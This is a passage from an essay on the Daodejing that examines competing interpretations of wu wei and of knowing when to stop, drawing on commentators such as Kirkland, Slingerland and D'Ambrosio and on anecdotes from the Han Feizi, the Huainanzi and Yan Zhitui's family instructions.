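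A ruler who accepts this argument still acts. He completes works in chapter 17, and supporting people is also an activity. But he stops once the people can manage without him. He may also find *wu wei* useful as a technique of rule, but this argument requires him to care how the people fare. It also requires them to fare better without force, which is often but not always true. If an upstream village takes all the water, the village below may need someone to interfere.

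O'Neill cites James Dorn and Ken McCormick, modern writers who read this argument as an early case for free markets, since the *Daodejing* says that people will grow wealthy by themselves if the ruler leaves them alone. O'Neill replies that wealth in the book does not just mean more goods, and that such readings miss the connection between increase and decrease. But the argument is incomplete, because it is a case for the king to stop giving orders and not for his subjects to stop acquiring things. Even if the king gave no orders, every farmer could still want his neighbour's field.

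### Is restraint natural?

O'Neill fills this gap with restraint, which he treats as part of return rather than *ziran*. But if *ziran* is the natural course, curbing even one's own desire looks like interference, and restraint would seem to go against nature.

O'Neill answers by separating three meanings of "natural". It can mean whatever happens when nothing gets in the way, a primitive original state, or the most general patterns in the world. *Ziran* in the *Daodejing* has the first meaning. Wang Bi's commentary adds some of the second meaning by treating *ziran* as a state to return to, but O'Neill does not find that in the *Daodejing* itself. Restraint is natural in the third sense, because those general patterns include drawing back as well as spreading out.

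O'Neill then assigns the outward movement to the people and the ten thousand things, which spread out like the tree that grows from a sprout in chapter 64 or the nine-storey tower that rises from a basket of earth. He assigns the inward movement to the sage, who in the same chapter desires not to desire, learns not to learn, and returns to what the crowd has passed by. O'Neill finds this inward direction in all the main passages on contentment. Attention returns from other people to oneself in chapter 33 and from goods to the body in chapter 44, and the horses return from the borders to the fields in chapter 46. On his account, restraint complements *ziran* by moving in the opposite direction.

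O'Neill argues that the sage's restraint is no less natural than the people's desires, because the impulse to desire and the impulse to curb desire both help to prolong life. The *Daodejing* praises the trained restraint of the sage as well as infants, whose desires are unrestrained. O'Neill thinks a reader who calls only the infant natural is bringing in a contrast between nature and nurture that the book does not contain.

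This explains very well how chapter 64 can favour both unforced growth and restraint. The evidence from chapter 46 is less secure. Its most literal case of return is the return of the horses, but the Guodian version has no horses, so that passage may come from a separate saying.

Chapter 25 raises a bigger difficulty. In it, humans take their form from the earth, the earth from the heavens, the heavens from the Dao, and the Dao from *ziran*. On the most common reading of that last step, the Dao has no model except its own course, so the Dao itself is *ziran*. But in chapter 40, the Dao moves by reversal. If both are true, reversal is part of *ziran*, and restraint would belong to *ziran* after all. Wang Zhongjiang avoids this by reading *ziran* in chapter 25 as a description of the ten thousand things, while the Dao's part is *wu wei*. O'Neill sets out both readings, but his thesis fits Wang's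 much better.

Even if O'Neill is right that restraint is natural, that is not a reason to practise it, because storms are natural too, and greed is common enough to count as a general pattern. O'Neill accepts that the *Daodejing* does not recommend copying every natural pattern. It recommends those that help a person or a state to last. The danger and reversal arguments already depend on the wish to last, so his account explains how restraint fits into the world without adding a fifth reason for it.

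### One more unit, free and safe

The four arguments give different answers about whether someone would still decline more if having more had none of its usual drawbacks. Suppose she has 50 units and a stranger offers her one more. Accepting it takes no money or effort and does not make her more likely to lose what she has.

If danger were her only reason for stopping, she would take the 51st unit. At 50 units, she has a 50 per cent chance of losing everything, so her expected holding is 25. The 51st unit leaves that chance unchanged and raises her expected holding to 25.5. She should also accept every later unit offered on the same terms.

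If the stranger makes the same offer to the neighbour who has 50 and wants 40, she still has no reason to accept, because another unit adds nothing she wants. She was not stopping because of the cost or the risk, so removing them changes nothing. Sufficiency therefore passes the test, but having no reason to take something is not quite a reason to refuse it. If the stranger left the unit on her doorstep, she might not bother to send it back. To refuse it, she would need something more, such as the desire not to desire that chapter 64 attributes to the sage.

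How someone who accepts reversal responds to the offer depends on whether she treats it as a maxim or as a law of the Dao. If she treats it as a maxim, she will take the unit, because the offer guarantees that this one will not cause a reversal. If she believes it is a law, she will decline when she thinks she is close to the turning point, but only because she thinks no unit beyond that point could be safe and so does not believe the stranger.

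The non-interference argument depends on whether a king's actions would leave other people worse off, whatever the risk to him. Even if he could take a province without losing a soldier or facing a revolt, he has a reason to decline it if its people do better without him. But the argument gives him no reason to leave a heap of jade on an empty hillside.

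## What is wu wei, and can anyone aim at it?

In one sense of the phrase, a king practises *wu wei* when he leaves a province alone because its people do better without him. The phrase has several other senses because readers still disagree about which kind of action the sage avoids. Most of the evidence comes from seven chapters of the *Daodejing*, and the sage is surprisingly active in some of them.

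### A busy kind of inaction

In chapter 2 of the *Daodejing*, the sage keeps to the business of *wu wei* and teaches without words. *Knowing Through the Body* (Krueger, 2009) quotes a translation in which the sage also develops things and sees them through to fruition, but takes no credit for them. The Chinese text even lists *wei*, the ordinary word for acting, among the things he does.

Chapter 3 describes how the sage governs. He does not honour the worthy or prize rare goods, so people have nothing to compete for or steal. He empties their hearts and fills their bellies, weakens their ambitions and strengthens their bones, and keeps them without knowledge or desire. The chapter ends with *wei wu wei*, "act without acting", after which everything is in order.

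In the received text of chapter 37, the Dao itself never acts, yet nothing remains undone. If lords and kings could hold to it, all things would transform by themselves, and without desire the world would settle by itself. The manuscripts differ. A reader of Language Log's *WU2WEI2* (2009), a post by the translator Victor Mair, compared Henricks's version of the Guodian slips with Mair's version of the Mawangdui silks. On the slips, the Dao constantly takes no action, with no mention of what gets done. On the silks, it is eternally nameless, and *wu wei* does not appear.

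The claim that nothing remains undone is still old, since it appears in the slips' version of chapter 48. There, students gain something every day, while people who practise the Dao lose something every day until they reach *wu wei*. The received version adds that anyone who wins the world does so by staying free of business (*wu shi*).

In chapter 57 of the Daodejing, more prohibitions make the people poorer, and more laws bring more robbers. The sage therefore does not act, and the people transform themselves. They grow rich because he takes up no business, and they become simple because he has no desires.

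Chapters 63 and 64 are the hardest to reconcile with idleness. Chapter 63 opens with "act without acting", then recommends dealing with difficult things while they are still easy and big things while they are still small. In chapter 64, the time to act on something is before it exists, yet a few lines later the sage does not act and so ruins nothing. Those two passages of chapter 64 appear separately in the slips, so an editor may have joined two sayings. But the received chapter 63 also combines acting early with not acting.

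### Four ways to read it

If *wu wei* means literal inaction, a king who practises it would not build a dyke even when a rising river threatens a town. Henricks's translation, in which the sage "does nothing", suggests this reading, and Kirkland defends something close to it in *"Responsible Non-Action" in a Natural World*. He defines *wei* as "human action intended to achieve results" and thinks the early Daoists opposed all of it, whatever the motive. But the *Daodejing* also advises dealing with problems while they are small, which is action intended to achieve a result, and it permits some wars, which can't be fought without acting.

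Edward Slingerland's *Effortless Action* (2003) takes *wu wei* to describe the state of the person who acts. Krueger quotes his account of a personal harmony in which actions flow freely and suit the situation, and adds the examples of a skilled swimmer who no longer recalls her coach's principles before each stroke and a good teacher who drops her lesson plan when a student asks something unexpected. On this reading, the daily losing in chapter 48 would be the loss of fixed patterns of behaviour, and the king could build his dyke as long as he did it with practised ease.

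Much of this reading's appeal comes from the *Zhuangzi*, which has a cook who carves oxen for years without blunting his knife. None of the seven chapters mentions a craftsman. Krueger grants that the *Daodejing* doesn't describe in detail how such action feels, and the sage of chapter 63 avoids difficulties by treating things as difficult, which sounds more like worry than flow. Ease can also serve bad ends, as it does for a skilled pickpocket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects a *wu wei* way of stealing, because in the ideal state the urge to steal would never arise. That seems right, but it depends on the sage's lack of greed, not on his skill.

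Other translators read wu wei as not coercing other people. In the versions of chapters 48, 63 and 64 that Krueger quotes, the sage does things "noncoercively". On this reading, the king may ask for volunteers or offer grain to anyone who will dig, but he may not drag farmers from their fields. This fits chapter 57, where a heavy-handed government makes people poor, better than it fits chapter 48. A hermit who unlearns something every day wasn't coercing anybody to begin with, so it is hard to see what he is losing.

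The remaining reading takes *wu wei* to be about purpose. D'Ambrosio, writing in Asian Studies' *Ecology in Asian Traditions* (2023), translates it as "not acting for", because *wei* most often suggests acting for some reason or goal. He cites the commentator Jiang Xichang, who thinks it is a person's purposes that decrease daily in chapter 48. Taken strictly, this would stop the king from building anything, even a dyke, since a dyke is for keeping water out. But D'Ambrosio agrees with the scholar Yang Lihua that no human being can do without goals altogether, and he recommends holding them more loosely. A runner can set out to enjoy a run rather than to cover ten kilometres, and the king can build his dyke but stay ready to abandon it if the river changes course.

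The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead contrasts *wu wei* with self-serving desire, so the restriction is on motives. On that account, the king can have purposes, provided they aren't about his own wealth or glory. He may aim to keep the town dry, but may not build in order to have a monument. This reading seems to fit the seven chapters best as a whole. It allows for early action in chapters 63 and 64, and chapters 3, 37 and 57 all connect *wu wei* with having no desires. It would also explain why so many of the examples are about coercion, because a ruler who wants nothing for himself has much less reason to force anybody.

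### How to swim and how far

Knowing when to stop (*zhizhi*) concerns how far an action goes, while *wu wei* concerns how it is done. Krueger's swimmer could glide perfectly through the water and still go too far out to get back. A beginner who thrashes his way to the buoy and then turns round has done better at *zhizhi*, even though his swimming isn't *wu wei*.

If *wu wei* means non-coercion, a person can also practice it without knowing when to stop. A man who buys old jars only from willing sellers, at fair prices, forces no one and can still fill his house with them. Similarly, in chapter 64, people often ruin an undertaking when it is almost complete, and the remedy is to take as much care at the end as at the beginning. This can help them finish a job, but not judge whether they should have taken on a smaller one.

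Literal inaction is the exception, because it fixes the extent of everything at zero. For the reading based on desire, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a looser connection. A sage would naturally drink less alcohol than other people because he doesn't crave it, but *wu wei* does not prescribe drinking less, since following such a rule would mean purposeful striving. On this account, a collector who doesn't crave jars will stop buying them without needing a limit, but gentle manners won't stop a collector who does crave them.

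### The words above the throne

Daoists were not the only people who admired a ruler who did nothing. The characters *wu wei* appear on a plaque above a throne in the Forbidden City in Beijing. According to an explanation passed on by a reader of Language Log, they recall a phrase from the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his followers, which means "do nothing and rule". This explanation is better than Mair's, which presents the characters as the famous dictum of the Daoists. The phrase describes Shun, a legendary king who governed well by composing himself and taking his place on the throne. E. Bruce Brooks, a specialist on the *Analects*, dates the passage to around 305 BCE, roughly when the Guodian slips were buried.

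It is odd to find the phrase above the seat of an emperor, who presumably wanted to stay in charge. In work published in 1970, the American sinologist Herrlee Creel explained such uses by separating two ideas called *wu wei*. One is an attitude of genuine non-action, which comes from having no desire to take part in human affairs. The other is a technique for gaining more control over them. Creel associated the attitude with the *Zhuangzi* and a "contemplative" Daoism, and the technique with the *Daodejing* and a "purposive" one. He thought Daoists might have taken the technique from Shen Buhai, a political thinker who died in about 337 BCE, although Roger Ames considers attempts to trace the origin of *wu wei* strained.

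The technique lets a ruler control a great deal while doing very little. A ruler who takes on every task himself soon makes mistakes, and his officials learn to flatter him by guessing what he wants. If he hides his preferences, they can't flatter him this way. He asks each official what he will achieve, leaves him to do it, and later compares the results with the promise. The ruler keeps for himself only the power to appoint and dismiss.

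An observer may be unable to tell which kind of *wu wei* a king is practising, because both kinds leave the people alone in ordinary times. The difference appears when interference would secure control better than restraint. Suppose a province grows restless and a week of force would settle it for good. A king who uses *wu wei* as a technique for keeping control should send the troops. A king who has no desire for control might still send them to protect somebody, but not to hold on to the province.

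Creel's division between the two books is probably too neat. The *Daodejing* has advice on winning the world in chapters 48 and 57, but in chapter 37 the world settles by itself once desire is gone. These chapters may differ because their compilers had different aims.

The Chinese writer Lu Xun (1881–1936) thought Laozi was simply inconsistent. In his outline history of Chinese literature, he noted that Laozi warned against using too many words, yet wrote indignant ones himself. He also wrote, in Mair's translation, that Laozi "valued non-action, yet wished to rule all under heaven".

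One reply to Lu Xun is that there may have been no single Laozi who wished for anything. Another depends on how chapter 48 is translated. Mair's version advises someone who desires to gain all under heaven, while the version D'Ambrosio quotes says that "taking up the world" relies on having no affairs, and doesn't mention anyone desiring it. The commentary attributed to Heshang Gong explains "taking" as governing, which is less ambitious still. The Guodian slips lack these lines in chapter 48, but they have the phrase about taking the world in chapter 57, so the ambition is not a late addition.

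How serious the inconsistency is depends on what *wu wei* means. If it means not coercing others, or acting with effortless skill, a person can consistently practise it and wish to rule. The inconsistency is much more serious if *wu wei* means acting without self-serving desire, because wanting the whole world is an extreme case of such desire. A defender could say that the compilers were advising kings who already wanted the world, without necessarily wanting it themselves. The compilers would then be consistent, but a king who gives up his desires in order to win the world would not be.

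### Trying not to try

Ordinary people face a milder form of the king's difficulty. A woman who reads chapter 48, admires it, and decides to practise *wu wei* is now trying to do something, when she had hoped to stop trying.

Early Chinese thinkers urged people to work towards a state in which they would no longer be working at anything, which Slingerland calls the paradox of *wu wei*. *Wu wei* excludes striving, but most people strive, and changing that on purpose would itself be a kind of striving. So people who lack *wu wei*, the only ones who need the advice, apparently can't reach it by aiming at it.

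Slingerland finds the same problem among the Confucians, who dealt with it in two opposite ways. Mencius, writing in the fourth century BCE, held that people are already good and only have to let their goodness grow. The uncarved wood of the *Daodejing* suggests something similar. But if *wu wei* is already in us, it is strange that we need a book to recover it. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that ease comes only after long and intensive training, but then it is unclear how years of forced practice could lead to unforced action. Slingerland concludes that the paradox is real and that neither approach resolves it.

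A natural reply is that the trying and the not trying happen at different times. Krueger's swimmer memorised principles and applied them with effort at first, but the effort disappeared as she improved. Chapter 48 can be read as describing the same sequence, since its practitioner loses and loses again *until* he reaches *wu wei*. This reply works well if *wu wei* is a skill, but less well if it is freedom from self-serving desire. A swimmer who trains for a gold medal may stop thinking about her strokes, but she doesn't usually stop wanting the medal. Likewise, a man who cultivates stillness so that people will admire him may become very good at it and still want their admiration just as much.

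Another reply is to aim at the conditions for wu wei instead of wu wei itself. Straining to fall asleep doesn't work, but a person can put out the lamp and lie down. The *Neiye*, the early text on inner training, similarly advises its reader to align the body and become tranquil, after which inner power will gradually come on its own. Chapter 3 applies much the same approach to a whole state, keeping rare goods out of favour so that people have less to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that governments might reduce desire this way, but adds that a true sage-ruler would never have valued such goods. The objection that going to bed is still a way of trying to sleep seems less serious than it sounds. The paradox needs the trying to continue to the end, but a person who lies down on purpose does nothing further before sleep comes.

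The two traditional commentaries disagree about whether everyone can take this route. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heshang Gong thinks sages are rare people born with a perfect endowment of *qi*. Everyone else can imitate them, cultivate their own *qi*, and reduce their desires, but cannot become a sage. Wang Bi thinks all human beings share the same essential nature and a sage is someone who has fully realised it, so anybody could in principle attain *wu wei* by removing what gets in the way. Wang Bi's view gives people more reason to try, but it also raises Slingerland's question of why people who already have this nature would need to try at all.

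### Wanting to want less

In chapter 64, the sage "desires not to desire" (*yu bu yu*), a paradox expressed in three characters. The phrase is old, and the Guodian slips also have it in chapter 57, where the received text describes the ruler only as being without desire.

People often desire not to desire something. A man who is trying to give up drink wants a cup of wine and also wants not to want it. Philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call his wish for the wine a first-order desire and his wish to be rid of that wish a second-order desire. The two conflict, but having both is not a contradiction. If his second-order desire is fulfilled, the craving goes away, and he no longer needs willpower every evening to pass the wine shop.

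The harder case is a desire to have no desires at all, because it is itself a desire. It can be satisfied only at the moment it ends, just as a person stops trying to fall asleep once asleep. That is unusual but possible, and many ordinary desires also end once people get what they want.

The sage may not need to give up all desire. In chapter 64, the next phrase is that he does not value goods that are hard to get, which suggests that the desires he wants to lose are for things like jade and rank. D'Ambrosio reports Yang Lihua's view that early Chinese thinkers never expected people to extinguish desire and instead looked for ways to handle it. If so, the sage can keep his desire to be free of greed, because that desire is not a form of greed.

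Heshang Gong's commentary removes the puzzle in another way, by reading the phrase as "desires what others do not desire". The sage wants plainness where other people want ornament. The grammar allows this reading, and the neighbouring line about returning to what the crowd has passed by supports it. But it makes the line less interesting, because the sage then desires in the same way as other people and differs only in what is desired.

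Even on the more familiar reading, a second-order desire can go wrong. Someone may want to be free of desire because it would make him superior to his neighbours. D'Ambrosio's runner faces a milder version of this problem. After giving up her ten-kilometre target, she may start telling herself that she *must* enjoy the run, which makes enjoyment her new target.

### Free markets and spicier food

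Economists and their critics have also debated *wu wei*, arguing over what happens when a government holds back. James Behuniak and Hans-Georg Moeller oppose the free-market reading that Dorn and McCormick favour.

Chapter 57 is the best evidence for a market reading, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that chapter 75 condemns heavy taxation. A Language Log reader connected the idea to Adam Smith's invisible hand and argued that central planning is unnatural. Another reader asked why, in that case, almost all of the largest American companies use central planning internally. The question is fair, because if "natural" means whatever people do when nobody forces them, markets and hierarchies both seem to be natural.

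The text contains more evidence against the market reading than for it. In the same list of warnings in chapter 57, sharp tools bring confusion and clever techniques bring strange things, and a supporter of enterprise would be unlikely to complain about either. The people end up simple as well as rich. The ruler of chapter 3 also tries to stop his subjects from wanting rare goods at all, a desire that merchants rely on. The compilers shared free-market economists' belief that officials often make things worse, but not their belief that people should be free to pursue whatever they want.

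D'Ambrosio develops this second point by pairing *wu wei* with contentment and with "not contending" (*bu zheng*). He thinks that not contending moves people away from some free-market ideas of the individual. He mainly criticizes what the sociologist Hartmut Rosa calls the logic of increase, by which many modern institutions have to grow just to stay stable. An economy that stands still counts as shrinking, and an academic who adds nothing to her CV for three years appears to have gone backwards.

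D'Ambrosio explains contentment with the example of spicy food. Someone who wants spicy food can eat some and be satisfied, but someone who wants *spicier* food can't, because there is always something spicier. That person is like the woman who always wanted twice what she had. D'Ambrosio also mentions a friend who lost a lot of weight by not eating when he was full. People found this hard to believe and kept asking about his diet.

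This is a convincing account of what goes wrong in a person, but it is less clear that it helps with institutions. A baker who is content with one shop may lose it to a rival who isn't, so the logic of increase can bind even people who don't want more. D'Ambrosio offers the *Laozi* and *Zhuangzi* only as aids to thinking. He says that they are poor tools for revolution, that their writers never imagined modern political institutions, and that nobody found environmentalism in them during two thousand years of commentary.

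### The child in the river

The most serious objection to *wu wei* is that it abandons people in danger. Mencius claimed that anybody who saw an infant about to fall into a well would feel alarm. Lee Yearley, who once taught with Kirkland at Stanford, built an assignment on this idea. Students had to explain what Mencius and Zhuangzi would each do if they were sitting on a riverbank and an infant floated past, apparently about to drown. One of Kirkland's students wrote that Mencius would jump in, and that Zhuangzi would do nothing because Mencius was already saving the baby.

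Kirkland rejects this answer because it assumes that the child's death would be bad and that somebody has to prevent it. On his reading, Zhuangzi would watch the child float by even if nobody else were there. Kirkland thinks the *Daodejing* supports the same conclusion, citing chapter 5, where heaven and earth are not benevolent and treat all things as straw dogs, and the sage treats people the same way.

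Kirkland denies that this is heartless, partly because nobody knows how things will turn out. He suggests that the infant in the river might grow up to be an ancient Chinese Hitler. He also retells a story from the second-century BCE *Huainanzi*, in which a man acquires a horse and his neighbours congratulate him. When his son falls off the horse and breaks a leg, they console him. Then the army comes to take the able-bodied young men and leaves the son behind.

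But perhaps the infant will grow up to prevent a war. If people know so little about consequences, they have no more reason to sit still than to jump. The same argument would also imply that a father should not feed his children.

Kirkland relies on his account of the Dao to break the tie. He attributes three beliefs to the early Daoists: the Dao exists, it works wisely and reliably without human help, and anything people do to improve on it will cause harm. On this view, a person who holds back leaves the child to the Dao, which will do better for the child than she would. Kirkland adds that the sage does help, in a way modern readers find hard to believe. By cultivating tranquillity, he comes into harmony with the Dao, and this benefits everything around him.

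This makes the position consistent, but it will persuade only people who already trust the Dao that far. Even they might wonder why the Dao could not be working through the person who jumps in. The *Daodejing* itself also contains evidence against Kirkland. In chapter 27 of the received text, the sage is always good at saving people and so abandons no one. The verb, *jiu*, is the ordinary word for rescue. Chapter 67 counts *ci* among the sage's three treasures. Most translators render it as "compassion", though Kirkland prefers "proper consideration".

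If *wu wei* means acting without self-serving desire, the objection mostly disappears, because a person can rescue a child and want nothing for herself. Mencius said that the alarm people feel when they see a child about to fall into a well has nothing to do with winning the parents' favour or a good name among the neighbours. The alarm comes at once, without calculation, so a rescue prompted by it could even count as *wu wei* in Slingerland's sense.

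Kirkland's caution is more useful for his other examples, such as a campaign to save the whooping crane or a law to stop a dam, because it is much easier to be wrong about them than about a drowning child. He points out that the dam's opponents are intervening just as much as its builders, and both sides can easily be wrong about what a river will do in fifty years.

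## How did people who followed the advice decide where to stop?

The *Daodejing* doesn't define "enough", so anyone who wanted to live by it had to decide for themselves where to stop. Early writers collected stories about people who found a stopping point and people who didn't. The *Han Feizi*, a collection under Han Fei's name, has two chapters on sayings that later became part of the *Daodejing*. Queen, who translates both chapters in *Han Feizi and the Old Master*, calls them the earliest known commentaries on the *Daodejing*. One of them, "Illustrating Lao", consists mostly of stories, and scholars disagree about whether Han Fei wrote it. The *Huainanzi*, a guide to government that Liu An, the king of Huainan, presented to the Han emperor in 139 BCE, also teaches through stories. According to *The Essential Huainanzi* (2012), its twelfth chapter has fifty-six anecdotes, each ending with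 a line from the *Daodejing*.

The compilers chose these stories to fit the sayings, so the stories can't show how often stopping helps. They are better evidence of what early readers thought the advice meant in practice.

### Conquerors who kept going

"Illustrating Lao" pairs the line in chapter 46 about not knowing contentment with the story of Zhi Bo, or Earl Zhi. His clan was one of six that had reduced the dukes of Jin to figureheads. He annexed the lands of two rival clans, Fan and Zhonghang, and immediately attacked a third, Zhao. The other two, Han and Wei, rebelled against him. His troops lost at Jinyang, and he died in 453 BCE. His enemies divided his territory, lacquered his skull and made it into a drinking cup.

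In this story, the reason to stop is danger. Zhi Bo should have stopped before his conquests drove the surviving clans together, but the story includes no sign by which he could have known when that was. He had already conquered two rivals and come out stronger. The commentary suggests a general test, in which survival comes first for a state and life comes first for a person. Beyond that, a ruler may dominate the other states and a private person may grow rich, provided that their desires don't bring them harm. By that test, Zhi Bo could have gone on conquering as long as it was safe.

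The *Huainanzi* explains how success can ruin a conqueror. A ruler of Wei asks his adviser Li Ke why the state of Wu perished, and Li Ke blames its countless battles and victories. The ruler objects that victories are good fortune. Li Ke replies that the battles exhausted the people and made them resentful, while the victories made their king arrogant and therefore reckless with the state's resources. This reversal argument is much stronger than an analogy with the weather because an adviser could look for the same chain of causes in his own state. But Li Ke doesn't say how many victories are too many. He even thinks Wu fell rather late, so the turning point was hard to see even in hindsight.

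Viscount Xiang led the Zhao clan, which Zhi Bo failed to destroy. In Liu An's collection, Xiang is about to eat when a messenger reports that his troops have captured two cities in one morning, and he looks worried. He explains, in almost the wording of chapter 23 of the Daodejing, that floods last no more than three days and violent winds don't last a morning. He says the Zhao clan's virtue has not yet amounted to anything, so capturing two cities in a morning must mean that the clan's end is near.

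His rule is that his gains should not outpace his virtue. This is more useful than a general fear of excess, because he knows what to improve. But it would let him take a third city once his conduct had improved, and he doesn't give back the first two. If someone had convinced him that his luck would hold, he would presumably have stopped worrying and kept taking cities.

### Fish, jade and stony land

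The full version of the same chapter includes the story of Gongyi Xiu, a minister who loved fish but refused every gift of it. Accepting one might lose him his post, and without the post he couldn't keep buying fish. His role fixed his stopping point because he could eat whatever fish his salary bought but none given as a favour, so he never had to ask how many were enough. The rule is unusually clear, but he kept it to avoid danger. He openly wanted the fish, and would have welcomed a gift that nobody could ever trace or hold against him.

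Zihan, an official known for his honesty, refused for a different reason. In "Illustrating Lao", a countryman from Song offers him a piece of jade. Zihan declines, telling the man that he treasures refusing it as much as the man treasures the jade. The commentary connects this to the line in chapter 64 about desiring not to desire. Zihan doesn't mention danger, so he would apparently have refused a safe gift too. His reason is close to sufficiency, but he also wants to be someone who does without. We can't tell from the story whether he would have felt the same if nobody had known about his refusal.

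In another anecdote from the *Huainanzi*, someone does turn down a gain in secret. An official named Mizi had governed the district of Shanfu for three years when Wuma Qi came in ragged clothes to see what had changed. At night he watched a fisherman catch fish and let them go. The man explained that Mizi didn't want people to take small fish, and all of these were small. He could have kept them all, since he had no idea that anyone important was watching. He decided which fish to release by their size, which he could check with his hands in the dark. But Mizi had chosen this limit, and the fisherman gives no reason of his own for following it. At the end of the story, Confucius credits Mizi's sincerity, which explains why people obeyed him but not why small fish should go back.

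Sunshu Ao, chief minister of Chu, limited the quality of what he owned. When King Zhuang offered him a reward after a victory, he asked for sandy, stony land near the Han River. The state took back such gifts by law after two generations, but nobody wanted Sunshu Ao's land, so his descendants kept it and made their ancestral sacrifices there for nine generations. He chose poor land to avoid danger, and he might well have asked for better soil if that law had not existed.

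His choice fits an unusual interpretation of chapter 46. Queen translates the fault it describes as "having something that can be coveted", so the blame falls on the owner of what others want. Other translators render the phrase as desirable things or the approval of desires. In the commentary's illustration, Duke Wen of Jin receives a gift of fox and leopard furs and sighs that the animals brought their deaths on themselves by having beautiful hides.

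This lets people find a stopping point by looking at their neighbours' wants instead of their own, but that point can be below what they need. One of the commentary's examples is a fox, which can't choose a duller coat. Others include the rulers of two small states, Yu and Guo, who came to harm because of their cities and territories, though a state has to have some territory.

### When is the work done?

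Chapter 9 advises people to withdraw when their work is done, but translations and quotations differ over what counts as done. In a version on Terebess Asia Online, a person retires "when the task is accomplished". In the *Huainanzi*, the line after Li Ke's speech advises withdrawing after achieving merit and establishing a reputation. A famous physician halfway through an operation has merit and a reputation but has not accomplished the task.

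Shu Guang, a court official of the first century BCE, quoted chapter 44 and the line from chapter 9 when he retired. According to the *History of the Han*, he was tutor to the heir apparent and had reached the rank that paid two thousand bushels of grain. He told his nephew, who also taught the prince, that they had made their names and might regret staying. He stopped because his own career was complete, although the prince was still a boy and had not finished his education.

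He feared regret, which is a reason based on danger, but what he did afterwards suggests that he also had another reason to stop. The emperor and the prince gave him gold when he left, and he spent it on feasts for relatives and friends instead of buying land. He said his descendants already had enough land to live on if they worked, and that more would make them lazy. He also said that people resent the rich, but a few more fields would hardly have put a retired tutor in much danger.

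When Duke Wen, who sighed over the furs, besieged the city of Yuan, he agreed with his ministers in advance on a limit of three days. Yuan had not surrendered by then, so he ordered a retreat. An officer protested that the city would fall in another day or two, but the duke answered that he would not give up his trustworthiness to get Yuan.

The duke's three-day limit was a poor estimate of how long the siege would take, but it was an excellent stopping point because everybody could tell when the three days were up. He stopped to keep his word, even though going on looked easy and safe, so none of the four reasons explains his decision. In the story, the people of Yuan were so impressed that they surrendered at once, and another city followed. The happy ending hides how much a person can lose by keeping such a promise. If Yuan had held out, the duke would have gone home with his reputation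 and no city, and it would have been much clearer how highly he valued his word.

### Restraint that ended badly

The same collections include two stories of people who gave up power and suffered for it, and someone who read only these would conclude that stopping is dangerous. In the first, King Wuling of Zhao cedes his throne to his son. "Illustrating Lao" compares him to a traveller separated from his baggage cart, because a ruler who leaves his throne loses control of his subjects. He died after living as a hostage. In the second, from the *Huainanzi*, a lord of Song keeps the pleasant job of handing out rewards and leaves executions and mutilations to his minister. The people learn to fear the minister, who murders the lord within a year.

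Some greedy people also do well. "Illustrating Lao" uses the lord of Yu as a warning against wanting to get things. Duke Xian of Jin offered him a fine horse and a jade disk in return for letting an army through to attack Guo. An adviser warned the lord that Guo protected Yu as lips protect teeth, but he accepted the gifts. Jin's army conquered Guo and then attacked Yu on the way home. Duke Xian wanted much more than the lord did, two whole states, and he got them. A later passage uses him to illustrate the saying that whoever wants to take must first give. Zhi Bo appears again in the same passage as another example. He sent a northern tribe a huge bell on a carriage, and the road they built to bring it home gave his troops a route of attack.

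The fall of Wu can support opposite lessons. Li Ke treats it as a warning about winning too often. The chapter "Illustrating Lao" uses it to show the cunning of Goujian, the king of Yue, who entered Wu's service after a defeat and encouraged its ruler to exhaust himself by attacking Qi. Both accounts could be true, but Goujian won because he refused to be content as a servant, and nobody in the chapter says he should have accepted that position.

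Some of the details are also doubtful. In one story from "Illustrating Lao", the physician Bian Que examines a duke who, as Queen notes, lived about two hundred years before or after him. Even if every detail were accurate, we would still need to know how many people in Zhi Bo's position kept attacking and died of natural causes.

Liu An's life is hard to use as evidence for either side. In 122 BCE, seventeen years after he presented a book full of warnings about stopping in time, he was accused of wanting to be emperor. He killed himself, and the court abolished his kingdom. He may not have followed his book's advice. But according to *The Essential Huainanzi*, some scholars suspect that the imperial government provoked or invented some of the earlier rebellions by regional kings in order to take their land. If it did the same to Liu An, his case is closer to the fox's than to Zhi Bo's,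 because he was ruined for what he had rather than for seeking more.

### Twenty people and ten *qing*

Yan Zhitui (531–590s) wrote for his sons and gave them numbers for how much is enough. He was an official who lived through the collapse of the Liang dynasty in southern China, narrowly escaped execution by rebels, and later served in the north. Xiaofei Tian translated his book in 2021 as part of *Family Instructions for the Yan Clan and Other Works*. The title of its chapter on contentment joins the characters for "stop" and "enough". Yan begins the chapter by observing that a person could reach the end of the universe, but human nature has no known boundary. He says people therefore have to set one by reducing their desires and learning to be content.

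A story in "Illustrating Lao" shows why he might have thought so. When the last Shang king had a pair of ivory chopsticks made, his uncle was alarmed. He expected the king to want cups of jade or horn instead of clay pots to match the chopsticks, then rare meats to go with the cups, then embroidered robes and a mansion to eat them in. Five years later the king had pools of wine, and soon afterwards he lost his kingdom. If each purchase makes the next one seem necessary, no later point is an obvious place to stop, and the uncle would have stopped before the chopsticks. But most people who buy one luxury do not go on to ruin themselves, so his rule would forbid many harmless pleasures.

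Yan allows his sons more than that.

| What | Yan's limit | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Slaves | Twenty, for a family of twenty | Size of the family |
| Good land | Ten *qing* | A plain number |
| House | Just adequate against wind and rain | Its purpose |
| Transport | One carriage with horses, in place of a walking stick | Its purpose |
| Savings | Several tens of thousands | Good and bad family events, and emergencies |
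| Public office | A middling rank, with fifty people above and fifty below | Position among other officials |

These limits allow a more comfortable household than the translation suggests. Tian translates *qing* as "acres", but a *qing* was much larger, and ten of them came to more than a hundred English acres. Yan doesn't consider what would be enough for the household's twenty slaves.

He also told his sons to distribute anything above this limit justly, and not to make up a shortfall by wicked means. A family can't always control how much a harvest brings in, but it can control how much it keeps by giving away the surplus, so it doesn't have to stop farming once it has enough. The *Huainanzi* tells of the Duke of Bo, who seized the state of Chu and could not bring himself to share the grain in its storehouses. An adviser told him to give it away or, failing that, to burn it, so that the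 people would have no cause to harm him. He did neither. Two days later a rival opened the stores to the people, and ten days after that captured the duke.

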